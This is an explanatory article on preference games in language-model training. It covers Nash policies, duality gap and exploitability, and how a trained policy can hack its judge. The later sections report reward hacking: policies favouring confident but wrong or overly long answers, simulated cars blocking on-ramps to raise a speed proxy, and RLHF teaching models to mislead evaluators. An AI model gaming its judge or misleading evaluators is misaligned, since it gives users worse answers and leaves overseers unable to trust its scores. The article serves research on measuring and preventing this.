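# Exploitability and the duality gap in preference games, and why they do not measure reward hacking

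## Judges, pairwise preferences and the game built on them

Exploitability and the duality gap are quantities from game theory that measure how much the best possible opponent would gain against a given strategy. Both are zero for a strategy that no opponent can beat. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied them to language models, in training methods that treat answering a prompt as a contest. Two models answer the same prompt, and the model whose answer a judge prefers wins. These methods aim to produce a model that no other model beats.

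The judge is usually another language model. Developers want to know which answer people prefer, or which answer is correct, and they use the judge as a stand-in because it can make millions of comparisons cheaply. A model can therefore be unbeatable according to the judge and still give bad answers. People also use the word "exploit" for this failure, which is easy to confuse with the game-theoretic sense of the word.

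### Training on comparisons

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to give useful answers. It is nearly impossible to write a formula for a useful answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other advises the student to say "I was busy" and leave the professor to deal with it. A human labeler marks the first as better, and the pair goes into a dataset with many thousands of others.

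Let x be a prompt and let y and y′ be two responses to it. A *policy* π assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A language model is a policy because it gives every possible response to a prompt some probability.

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the comparisons into scores. Developers train a reward model, which takes one response and returns a number r(y), and they connect the numbers to the labelers' choices through the *Bradley–Terry model*:

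P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The left side is the probability that y wins the comparison. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A second training stage then changes the language model so that its responses score higher.

Developers rarely let that second stage run freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* μ, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty uses the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how different one probability distribution is from another:

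KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that μ rarely gives. If μ gives a certain response half the time and π always gives it, the divergence is log 2, about 0.7. If μ gives that response once in a thousand times, the divergence is about 6.9. If μ never gives it, the divergence is infinite.

The full objective is the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises it has π(y) proportional to μ(y)·e^(r(y)/τ). Suppose the reference policy μ gives two responses equally often and one scores 0.1 higher. The odds in favour of the higher-scoring response are 1.1 to 1 with τ = 1 and 7.4 to 1 with τ = 0.05. A weak penalty therefore turns a small difference in score, even a mistaken one, into a large difference in how often the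 policy gives each response.

### Why some researchers drop the score

A score puts all responses in a single order, and the preferences of a group may have no such order. Suppose one third of a population ranks three responses y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, another third ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and the last third y₃, y₁, y₂. Each person is perfectly consistent. But two thirds of them prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. These are the win rates of each row against each column:

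| | against y₁ | against y₂ | against y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| y₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y₃ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied it in elections. A reward that agreed with the majorities would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no pair of responses ties, some reward agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. Bradley–Terry also requires the size of each majority to fit its formula.

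Fitting Bradley–Terry to the cycle above gives all three responses the same score, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in every pair. Any small imbalance in the data then decides which response scores highest. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a population of three nearly equal groups with cyclic preferences. Maximizing the reward produces a policy that always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the group sizes switches it to a different one.

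How often cycles occur in practice is less clear. Liu and colleagues show that if labelers rank the responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, and that this still holds if some responses are moderately more popular than others. Real labelers agree much more than that on many prompts, so the result is more relevant to matters of taste. Other papers have counted cycles directly in the judgments of language models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more cycles when the compared models were close in quality, and more with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge than with GPT-4-Turbo.

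Some of this could be noise, since a judge whose choices vary between close answers will sometimes produce a cycle by chance. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items many times, on four tasks. Even with the wording and order of presentation fixed, the inconsistencies were too large for any single ranking with independent noise to explain. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. The paper's statistic also counts milder violations, in which the majorities have the wrong sizes but form no cycle, so it does not measure how often cycles occur.

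Even without cycles, the policy with the highest average reward can differ from the one that wins the most comparisons. Munos and colleagues give an example in which Bradley–Terry holds exactly, but the policy has to keep certain responses in a fixed proportion. Because of this constraint, one policy has a higher average reward than another but loses slightly more than half of their comparisons. In their own test on summaries, however, comparing responses directly helped only modestly. A model that saw both responses together agreed with human raters about 78% of the time at its peak, against 76% for a reward model of the same size.

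### The preference game

The alternative is to model the comparison directly. A *preference function* P takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and returns P(y ≻ y′), the probability that y is preferred. The notation omits the prompt. Developers can train a model on human comparisons to produce this probability, or prompt an existing language model to say which response is better.

The theory requires one property, *antisymmetry*: P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y). If y beats y′ 70% of the time, then y′ beats y 30% of the time. A response compared with itself has a win probability of one half. A prompted judge can violate antisymmetry by favouring whichever response comes first. Averaging the judge's results over both orders restores it.

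Preferences between responses give preferences between policies. The *win rate* P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(y ≻ y′) over prompts and over responses y from π and y′ from π′. A *best response* to π is a policy with the highest win rate against it. Because a win rate is an average over responses, a best response never needs to randomize. It can always give, for each prompt, the response that does best against π. In the cycle above, the best response to "always y₁" is "always y₃", which wins two thirds of the time. Against a policy that gives y₁ half the time and the other two a quarter each, "always y₃" is still the best response but wins only 13 times in 24.

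In the *preference game*, two players each submit a policy, and each receives its win rate against the other. The two payoffs always add up to one. A *Nash policy* is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When both players submit one, neither can raise its win rate by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In the cycle, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time, and every opponent wins exactly half its comparisons against it.

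The probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities, and not always in the obvious way. If y₁ beats y₂ 90% of the time, while y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁ only 60% of the time each, the Nash policy chooses y₁ and y₂ one sixth of the time each, and chooses y₃, the response outside the lopsided contest, two thirds of the time.

A Nash policy always exists when there are finitely many responses and policies can randomize freely. The proof starts from the fact that a player can always copy the opponent. By antisymmetry, P(π ≻ π) = 1 − P(π ≻ π), so a policy scores exactly one half against its own copy. Therefore no policy can guarantee itself more than one half, and no opponent can hold every policy below one half. Von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) states that the most one player can guarantee in such a game equals the least to which the opponent can hold that player. Since the first quantity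 is at most one half and the second is at least one half, both equal one half. A policy that guarantees one half wins at least half the time against every policy, so it is a Nash policy. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) gives the argument on a scale from −1 to 1, where the value of the game is zero.

A Nash policy for the cycle requires randomization. A player who had to pick a single response could guarantee at most one third, whichever response they chose. The theorem also assumes that players can choose any probability distribution over responses. A particular neural network can represent only some of these distributions, and within that smaller set there may be no Nash policy unless players can also randomize between networks.

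A Nash policy does not always mix responses, even when the preferences contain cycles. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, it consists of a single response exactly when that response beats every other one by a majority. In their example, three of four responses form a cycle, but the Nash policy always gives the fourth, which narrowly beats each of them, winning 51% to 53% of comparisons. When there are no cycles, the response at the top of the order always beats all the others, so a perfect reward model and a preference game lead to the same response.

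That conclusion assumes no penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, but in practice there nearly always is one. Munos and colleagues subtract τ·KL(π‖μ) from the first player's payoff and add τ·KL(π′‖μ), so that each player is penalised for its own divergence from μ. They prove that this game has exactly one Nash policy. They include the penalty because a learned preference function is likely to be more accurate on responses like those μ gives, and because developers may want to stay near a model they know to be safe.

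*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and, independently, to Peter Fishburn in 1984, who studied it as a way to choose by lottery when an election has no clear winner. Dudík and colleagues named it the *von Neumann winner*, and *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls it the *minimax winner*.

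### Two preferences under one symbol

These definitions apply whether P represents the considered views of a nation or the outputs of a small model that favors long answers. Papers on preference games often use a single P throughout, which hides the difference that reward hacking depends on, between the preferences of the judge used in training and the preferences that judge is meant to represent.

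The *proxy preference*, P̂, is the one the training algorithm queries. It is whatever the judge returns, including errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that Nash methods usually hold P̂ fixed while the policy changes. The *true preference*, P*, is the one the judge is meant to stand in for. Each preference has its own win rates, best responses and Nash policies. An algorithm that queries only P̂ can find a Nash policy for P̂, but whether that policy does well under P* depends on how the two preferences are related.

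Researchers do not agree on what P* is. Munos and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers y to y′. Under this definition, the majority cannot be wrong, and P* can contain cycles.

Another candidate is the verdict of a careful human with the time and knowledge to check both responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a related assumption behind much reward modelling, that disagreements between annotators are noise around a common truth. If that assumption holds, the opinion of a hurried crowd is already a proxy for that truth before anyone trains a judge on it.

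For some tasks, P* can be determined by a checkable fact, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right number. A correct response then beats an incorrect one with probability 1, two correct or two incorrect responses tie, and cycles cannot arise. But correctness is only part of what people want from an answer. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards of this kind, mixed languages in its responses, and that its developers later added demonstrations and preferences to fix this.

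The choice of P* determines what counts as hacking, which roughly means gaining under P̂ while losing under P*. Suppose a medical question has two responses, one fluent and confident but wrong, the other hesitant but right, and 70% of people prefer the wrong one, as does the judge. If P* is the preference of a random person, the judge is correct, and a model that learns to give the confident answer is doing what its developers asked. If P* is medical fact, the judge is wrong and the model is hacking it.

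Measuring any of these directly is usually too expensive in experiments. Munos and colleagues trained their policies against a judge with 3 billion parameters, then compared them using a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large. They also write P* for the larger model's verdicts, though they call that model a surrogate for human preferences. A second judge can expose errors that only the first makes, but if both have the same weakness, a policy that exploits it will score well with both.

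## The duality gap: how much the best opponent gains

Training rarely reaches a Nash policy exactly, so researchers need a measure of how far a policy falls short. The *duality gap* compares the most that any opponent can win against π with the least that π can win against any opponent:

gap(π) = max P(π′ ≻ π) − min P(π ≻ π′)

The maximum and the minimum both run over every policy π′. In a preference game the same opponent attains both. By antisymmetry, the opponent that wins most often against π is also the one that π beats least often. If this best response wins a fraction w of the comparisons, the first term is w and the second is 1 − w, so

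gap(π) = w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

The gap is never negative, because a copy of π wins half the time against π. It is zero exactly when π is a Nash policy, and it reaches 1 when some opponent wins every comparison.

Rock-paper-scissors is a preference game with three responses, if a tie counts as half a win. The table gives the win rate of each pure opponent against three policies. It omits mixed opponents because a best response never needs to randomize.

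| Policy | Rock's win rate | Paper's win rate | Scissors' win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| always rock | 50% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.25 |

In the last row, paper beats rock half the time and ties with paper a quarter of the time, which gives 0.5 + 0.125 = 62.5%. A high win rate against one opponent is poor evidence of a small gap. For example, "always rock" (second row) wins every comparison with "always scissors" but has the largest possible gap.

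The size of the gap also depends on how strong the preferences are. In the earlier cycle with two-thirds majorities, the policy that always gives one response has a gap of 1/3 instead of 1, and the 50–25–25 policy has a gap of 1/12 instead of 1/4. If the judge tossed a coin for every comparison, every policy would have a gap of zero.

Papers use different scales for the same shortfall. Exploitability in the game-theoretic sense is w − 1/2, half the duality gap, so the 50–25–25 policy has an exploitability of 0.125. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity "suboptimality". Swamy and colleagues score each comparison from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles every difference.

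*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the formula for the gap but replaces the win rate with the payoff in the KL-penalized game. The best opponent then gives each response a probability proportional to μ(y)·e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ), which is the RLHF formula with a win rate in place of the reward.

The penalized gap is zero at the Nash policy of the penalized game, but that policy's ordinary gap, measured in the original game, can be positive. Suppose the reference policy μ is the 50–25–25 policy in rock-paper-scissors. With τ = 0.1, the penalized Nash policy plays rock 35.0% of the time, paper 36.6% and scissors 28.4%. Paper beats it 53.3% of the time, so its ordinary gap is 0.07. With τ = 1, the proportions are 48.7%, 28.6% and 22.7%, and the ordinary gap is 0.26, slightly larger than μ's.

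### How self-play shrinks the gap

One could look for a Nash policy by training a best response to the current policy, then a best response to that, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors this leads from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and the gap stays at 1 throughout. Practical methods take smaller steps. In round t, they raise the probability of each response according to how often it beats the current policy:

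π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · e^(η·P(y ≻ π_t))

Here η is the learning rate. If the 50–25–25 policy takes one step with η = 1, the probability of paper rises from 25% to 28% and the probability of scissors falls from 25% to 22%. The update is a form of *online mirror descent*. Each step maximizes the win rate against the current policy minus 1/η times the KL divergence from that policy. The KL term keeps the step small.

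The reason this works involves *regret*, a standard quantity in the theory of repeated decisions. A learner's regret after T rounds, Reg(T), is what the best single policy would have earned against the same opponents minus what the learner earned. For a *no-regret* learner, Reg(T)/T approaches zero as T grows, whatever the opponents do. Online mirror descent has this property when η is chosen to suit the number of rounds.

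Suppose a no-regret learner plays against itself. In every round its opponent is its own current policy, so by antisymmetry it earns exactly one half. A fixed policy π′ would have earned the average of P(π′ ≻ π_t) over the rounds. This equals its win rate against the *average policy* π̄, which picks one of the T past policies at random and answers with it. The best fixed policy would therefore have earned the best response's win rate against π̄. Subtracting one half gives

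Reg(T)/T = max P(π′ ≻ π̄) − 1/2

The right side is the exploitability of π̄, so the duality gap of π̄ is 2·Reg(T)/T. Swamy and colleagues prove a bound of this form for their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), run with any no-regret learner.

In most two-player games, this kind of training requires two learners. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the players face different problems. In a preference game, both players want to win the same comparison. Two copies of a model that start out identical face the same opponent and receive the same payoffs, so they make the same updates and stay identical. Developers can then keep just one copy, which matters when a single model fills most of the available memory.

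Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on a game with three options and cyclic preferences, where they could calculate the exact Nash policy. SPO came very close to that policy for a range of population sizes, while training on a reward model typically ended at a single option. Their other tests used simulated robots, not language models. In those tests, the reward for each new attempt was the fraction of comparisons it won against a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts.

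How fast the gap shrinks depends on the learning algorithm. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that after T rounds of ordinary mirror descent, the average policy's gap is at most 4√D/√T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. With 1,000 responses and a uniform start, D is log 1,000, about 6.9, so the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 1.1 million rounds.

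The paper's own algorithm, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), needs about 1,050 rounds for the same guarantee, because its bound is 4√D/T. Before each round, it makes an extra update using the previous round's win rates as a forecast of the next round's. The forecast is usually close because in self-play the opponent changes only as fast as the learner does. SPO also reaches a rate of roughly 1/T, without a forecast, when one policy clearly beats all the others.

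These guarantees are too loose to be informative at the scale of a language model. For a task with H steps and |A| actions at each step, Swamy and colleagues give a bound of 8H√(log|A|/T) after T rounds. An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has H = 100 and |A| = 100,000, so the bound stays above 1 for the first seven million rounds. The bound proves that the gap eventually vanishes if the learner follows the algorithm exactly, but it doesn't rule out any possible gap in a realistic training run.

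### From the average policy to the last one

The regret argument concerns the average policy, which developers rarely use. To use it, they would have to store every past version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. They normally keep the last version, whose gap can grow even while the average policy's gap shrinks. In the single step from the 50–25–25 policy, for example, paper's win rate rises from 62.5% to 63.9%, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.28. In later steps, the policy circles the Nash policy without settling on it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, show the same problem with standard reinforcement learning methods in Kuhn poker, a three-card game.

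A KL penalty can stop the circling, because it adds a steady pull towards μ. Munos and colleagues use this in their algorithm, Nash-MD. In each round, they mix the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying π_t(y)^(1−ητ) by μ(y)^(ητ) and rescaling. The model then takes a mirror-descent step from this mixture, with the mixture as its opponent. They prove that each round multiplies the KL divergence between the penalized Nash policy and the current policy by at most 1 − ητ, then adds at most 2η². With a suitably decreasing learning rate, the divergence after T rounds is at most

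8 / (τ²(T + 1))

This holds for the last policy. With τ = 0.1, about 80,000 rounds guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01. By a standard inequality, every opponent's win rate against the trained policy is then within about 7 percentage points of its win rate against the penalized Nash policy. With τ = 0.01, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many rounds.

Munos and colleagues trained summarization models against opponents that mixed in different amounts of the reference policy. According to the larger judge, PaLM 2 Large, the model whose opponent had a 12.5% share of the reference policy beat the model trained by pure self-play in 59% of comparisons. It beat the model trained only against the fixed reference policy in 84%.

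Sampling from a mixture of two language models is slow, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed the INPO algorithm to avoid it. The current model writes two responses and the judge picks a winner. Training then moves the log-odds of the winner over the loser, measured relative to the reference policy and the previous policy, towards a fixed target. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound like Nash-MD's for the last policy, and a 1/√T bound on the penalized gap of the average policy. Both proofs assume a limit on how far the policy's probabilities move from those of μ. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that nobody has verified this assumption and that it is hard to guarantee.

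EGPO adds a look-ahead to each round. It takes a trial step, measures each response's win rate against the trial policy, then returns to the current policy and takes the real step using those win rates. With exact win rates, the bound on the penalized gap of the last policy shrinks by a constant factor each round, which is much faster than 1/T. With a small enough penalty, EGPO also reaches any chosen gap ε in the original game, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε.

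The constant factor depends heavily on the number of responses, |Y|, because the proof requires a learning rate below about 1/(2|Y|). With a penalty strength of 0.1, the bound halves about every 50 rounds in a game with three responses, but only about every 14,000 rounds with 1,000 responses. If the win rates are noisy estimates, the bound stops shrinking at a level set by the noise.

Most of these proofs assume that training can adjust each response's probability separately. In a neural network the responses share parameters, so raising the probability of one changes others. Tiapkin and colleagues analyze this harder case and prove that, under certain regularity conditions, plain self-play converges if the KL penalty is strong enough.

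To remove that requirement, they use a *proximal-point* method, which splits training into stages. Each stage solves the game with an added penalty for moving away from the previous stage's policy. The penalty makes the game easier to solve, and it does not change the final solution because its reference policy is updated at each stage. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the previous stage's policy with a running average of the model's recent parameters.

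Nash-MD, INPO and Nash Prox are all designed to find the Nash policy of the penalized game. To find the original game's Nash policy, Wang and colleagues periodically replace the reference policy with the latest solution. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) do the same and prove that the last policy converges even if each stage is solved only approximately. Their theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives a positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. This assumption fails whenever one response beats all the others, because the Nash policy then always gives that response.

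A comparison of the methods used a game with three responses, in which two of the pairwise majorities were 90% and the third was 80%. INPO settled on a policy with a positive gap, three other methods cycled, and only COMAL's gap approached zero.

Training a real model was less stable. With INPO, the win rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, fell rapidly after the sixth of 18 rounds. Training became stable only with KL penalties about 50 times stronger, which also limited how much the model could improve.

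### Measuring the gap

In a small game, a program can calculate the gap exactly. It uses the table of preferences to find each response's win rate against π, takes the highest, w, and computes 2w − 1. A language model has far too many possible responses for this. There are 10^500 sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the best response may differ from prompt to prompt.

Researchers can train an opponent by holding π fixed and rewarding a second model for beating it. They then measure how often the second model wins. The best response wins at least as often, so this win rate gives a lower bound on the gap. If the opponent wins 54% of comparisons, the gap is at least 2 × 0.54 − 1 = 0.08, apart from sampling error. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points on the win rate and 0.06 on the gap. The bound applies only to the preference used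 to score the comparisons.

An opponent that fails to win doesn't give an upper bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained opponents with search and reinforcement learning. Their estimates converged to the exact exploitability in small games. In games too large for exact calculation, their opponents learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, the self-play method known for its strength at chess and Go.

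Weak opponents can also make the ranking of policies unreliable. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents for the board game Diplomacy, played without negotiation. Against an opponent that used only a few samples, two agents trained by reinforcement learning seemed less exploitable than the supervised agent they started from. The difference was less clear against the strongest opponents found.

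Another error is to choose an opponent and score it on the same data, because part of its success is then luck. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) avoids this error in a study of matching pennies. For each prompt, it used half of the model's replies to choose the opponent's action and the other half to score it. Across six language models, the opponent gained between 16% and 56% of its equilibrium payoff when the models had no source of random numbers. When they had one, the gains were between −1.5% and 14%.

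A model may still be exploitable when an opponent fails to gain against it. The opponent's gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 was −1.5%, slightly worse than at equilibrium, but the study's upper bound for an opponent that knew the model's exact probabilities was a gain of 14%. This bound could be calculated because the game has so few actions. No comparable method exists for free-form answers from a language model.

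Recent papers on preference games report the gap only for small games. Zhou and colleagues plot it for games with a short list of responses, Wang and colleagues plot it for Kuhn poker, and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues plot it for their three-response cycle. Tiapkin and colleagues measure suboptimality in rock-paper-scissors and in artificial games with random preferences. All four papers report win rates instead for language models, as do Munos and colleagues and the INPO paper.

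Some of those win rates imply lower bounds on the gap. COMAL beat INPO in 64.2% of comparisons according to the judge used to train both, so INPO's policy had a gap of at least 0.28 under that judge. COMAL won more than 60% of its comparisons with every other method tested, but its own gap is unknown because nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat it.

Win rates against a fixed opponent are even less informative and can rank policies in the wrong order. In Zhou and colleagues' language-model experiment, Nash-MD beat the reference policy about 73% of the time, while Wang and colleagues' method beat it 70% to 72% of the time. But in direct comparisons, Wang and colleagues' method beat Nash-MD 51% to 54% of the time.

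## Hacking the judge: how proxy and true preference come apart

The duality gap measures how far an opponent can exploit a policy. In reward hacking, the policy exploits its judge, so we can no longer use the judge's verdicts to determine how much damage it does.

| | Exploiting a policy | Exploiting a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | an opposing policy | the policy in training |
| Victim | the policy in training | the judge, and anyone who relies on it |
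| Scorer | usually P̂ | P*, set against P̂ |
| Quantity measured | the best opponent's win rate above one half | the policy's loss under P* while it gains under P̂ |

A policy that always gives the confident but wrong answer to the earlier medical question exploits the judge when that answer wins. An opponent exploits the policy by finding an answer the judge favors even more, whether or not that answer is right.

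### Definitions for scalar rewards

Most formal work on hacking concerns rewards, where each policy has a value of its own. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines a proxy reward as *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and a policy change that raises the proxy return (the average total reward) never lowers the true return.

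Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms. Any set that scores higher on this proxy includes at least one more of the counted rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. But the proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomize. Cleaning just the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, scores an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's measure. Always cleaning just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's measure.

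Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can randomize freely, and neither reward is the same for every policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A proxy that ranks individual responses correctly can still be hackable. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that chooses the worst or the best response with equal probability averages 0.5 on both rewards. Switching to the middle response raises the proxy reward to 0.6 but lowers the true reward to 0.4.

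The same theorem applies to policies that already score well on the proxy, so considering only those does not help. If we consider only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. But a language model can vary its probabilities continuously, so nearly every learned reward is hackable in this sense.

That makes the definition a poor test of whether hacking has occurred. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, since training may never reach the policies the proxy misranks. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find.

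Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as the model before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes cases like optimizing the exact opposite of the true reward, where the result is bad but the proxy was never reasonable. A mediocre result that still improves on the base policy does not count as hacking.

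One test uses a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The true reward penalizes total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely but left everyone on the ramps stuck. The commute-time penalty was about 25 times as large as under the base policy. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation in ordinary driving did not reveal this problem. The definition allows for this because the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely reaches.

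### A working definition for preferences

In a preference game a policy has no score of its own, only win rates against other policies. The base policy can serve as the fixed point of comparison. Let π₀ be the base policy, usually the reference policy μ. A policy π hacks the judge if

P̂(π ≻ π₀) > 1/2 and P*(π ≻ π₀) < 1/2

For example, the judge might prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's 70% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. As with rewards, the judge should be a reasonable proxy to begin with, which here means that it mostly agrees with P* on pairs of responses from π₀.

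Both conditions must apply to the same pair of policies, because true preferences can contain cycles. Under P*, a second policy can beat π₀, a third can beat the second, and π₀ can still beat the third. Training could move through these policies in order, with a real improvement at each step, and end with one that loses to π₀. A judge that matched P* would also prefer π₀ to the third policy, so this would not be hacking.

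The definition ignores the size of the disagreement. Win rates of 50.1% under P̂ and 49.9% under P* count as hacking, while rates of 95% and 51% do not, even though the judge's win rate greatly overstates the improvement. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* uses a margin to handle near-ties in single comparisons. It calls a comparison *ε-adversarial* if the average prediction of a group of judges reverses the true preference and the true probability is more than ε away from one half. With ε = 0.3, at least 80% of the true preference has to lie on one side. Developers could apply a similar margin to win rates, but reporting both win rates is more informative than a yes or no.

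### Three measures of the judge's error

On a single pair of responses, the judge's error is the distance between P̂(y ≻ y′) and P*(y ≻ y′). There are several ways to summarize these errors:

- The *training error* is the average over the comparisons used to train the judge.
- The *worst error* is the largest over all possible pairs.
- The *on-policy error* is the average over what the trained policy actually writes, with y from π and y′ from π₀.

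Hacking requires on-policy error. If a policy's win rate is 70% under P̂ and 40% under P*, the on-policy error and the worst-case error are both at least 0.3, even if the training error is close to zero.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain flawed response once in 1,000 times, and the judge is trained on pairs of the reference policy's responses. The judge gives the flawed response a 95% chance of beating any other, but the true probability is 5%. All the other responses tie with one another, and the judge is right about them. The flawed response appears in about 0.2% of the training comparisons, so the training error is only 0.0018, while the worst error is 0.9. If the trained policy always gives the flawed response, its on-policy error is also about 0.9.

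Training can reach such a policy quickly. With a KL penalty of strength τ = 0.05, the policy that best responds to the reference policy gives the flawed response 89% of the time. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* describes this as optimization amplifying the judge's errors instead of averaging over them. More data from the same source may not expose the flaw. If the reference policy gave the flawed response once in a million times, 100,000 comparisons would have an 82% chance of not including it. The measured training error would then be zero, and a test set of the same size would probably miss the flaw too.

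*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term *reward-model generalization gap* for the mismatch between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimized policy's responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise distinguishes how well a reward model fits the preference data from how well it behaves under optimization. It lists repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated answers as examples of responses that a reward model scores highly but people rate poorly.

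Even on ordinary test data, a preference model's average error rate can hide large differences between comparisons. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and tested them on 37,614 comparisons with new prompts. Their average prediction favored the wrong response 24.3% of the time. The error rate was 8.0% among the tenth of comparisons on which the models agreed most, and 40.6% among the tenth on which they disagreed most. If a policy drifted towards the disputed comparisons, the judge would be much less reliable than the overall error rate suggests. The responses came from the dataset, so these are not on-policy errors. The answers treated as correct were another language model's verdicts, which may be biased.

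### Estimating the on-policy error

The most direct method is to show people responses sampled from π and π₀, in random order, and compare the win rate from their ratings with the judge's on the same pairs. The difference tests the working definition, but it can understate the on-policy error because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. The result applies only to the policy that wrote the responses, so researchers need new ratings whenever training changes the policy much. The ratings can also be wrong, as *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites evidence that RLHF can teach models to mislead human evaluators.

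Some tasks have answers that a program can check. Zhou trained models on math problems using a judge without access to the correct answers, and separately checked the final answers without using the results in training. The difference between the share of answers the judge accepted and the share that were correct showed how far off the judge was. That judge scored answers one at a time, but for a judge that compares pairs, researchers could count how often it picks a wrong answer over a right one. The method requires few resources and is hard to exploit, but it measures only correctness.

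For open-ended answers, researchers usually turn to a second judge, as Munos and colleagues did. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash for this purpose in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. A weakness that both judges share can hide most of the error. Suppose a policy has learned to sound confident, so that the training judge prefers it 80% of the time when the true rate is 30%. If the second judge has a similar bias and prefers the policy 75% of the time, the error appears to be 5 percentage points instead of 50.

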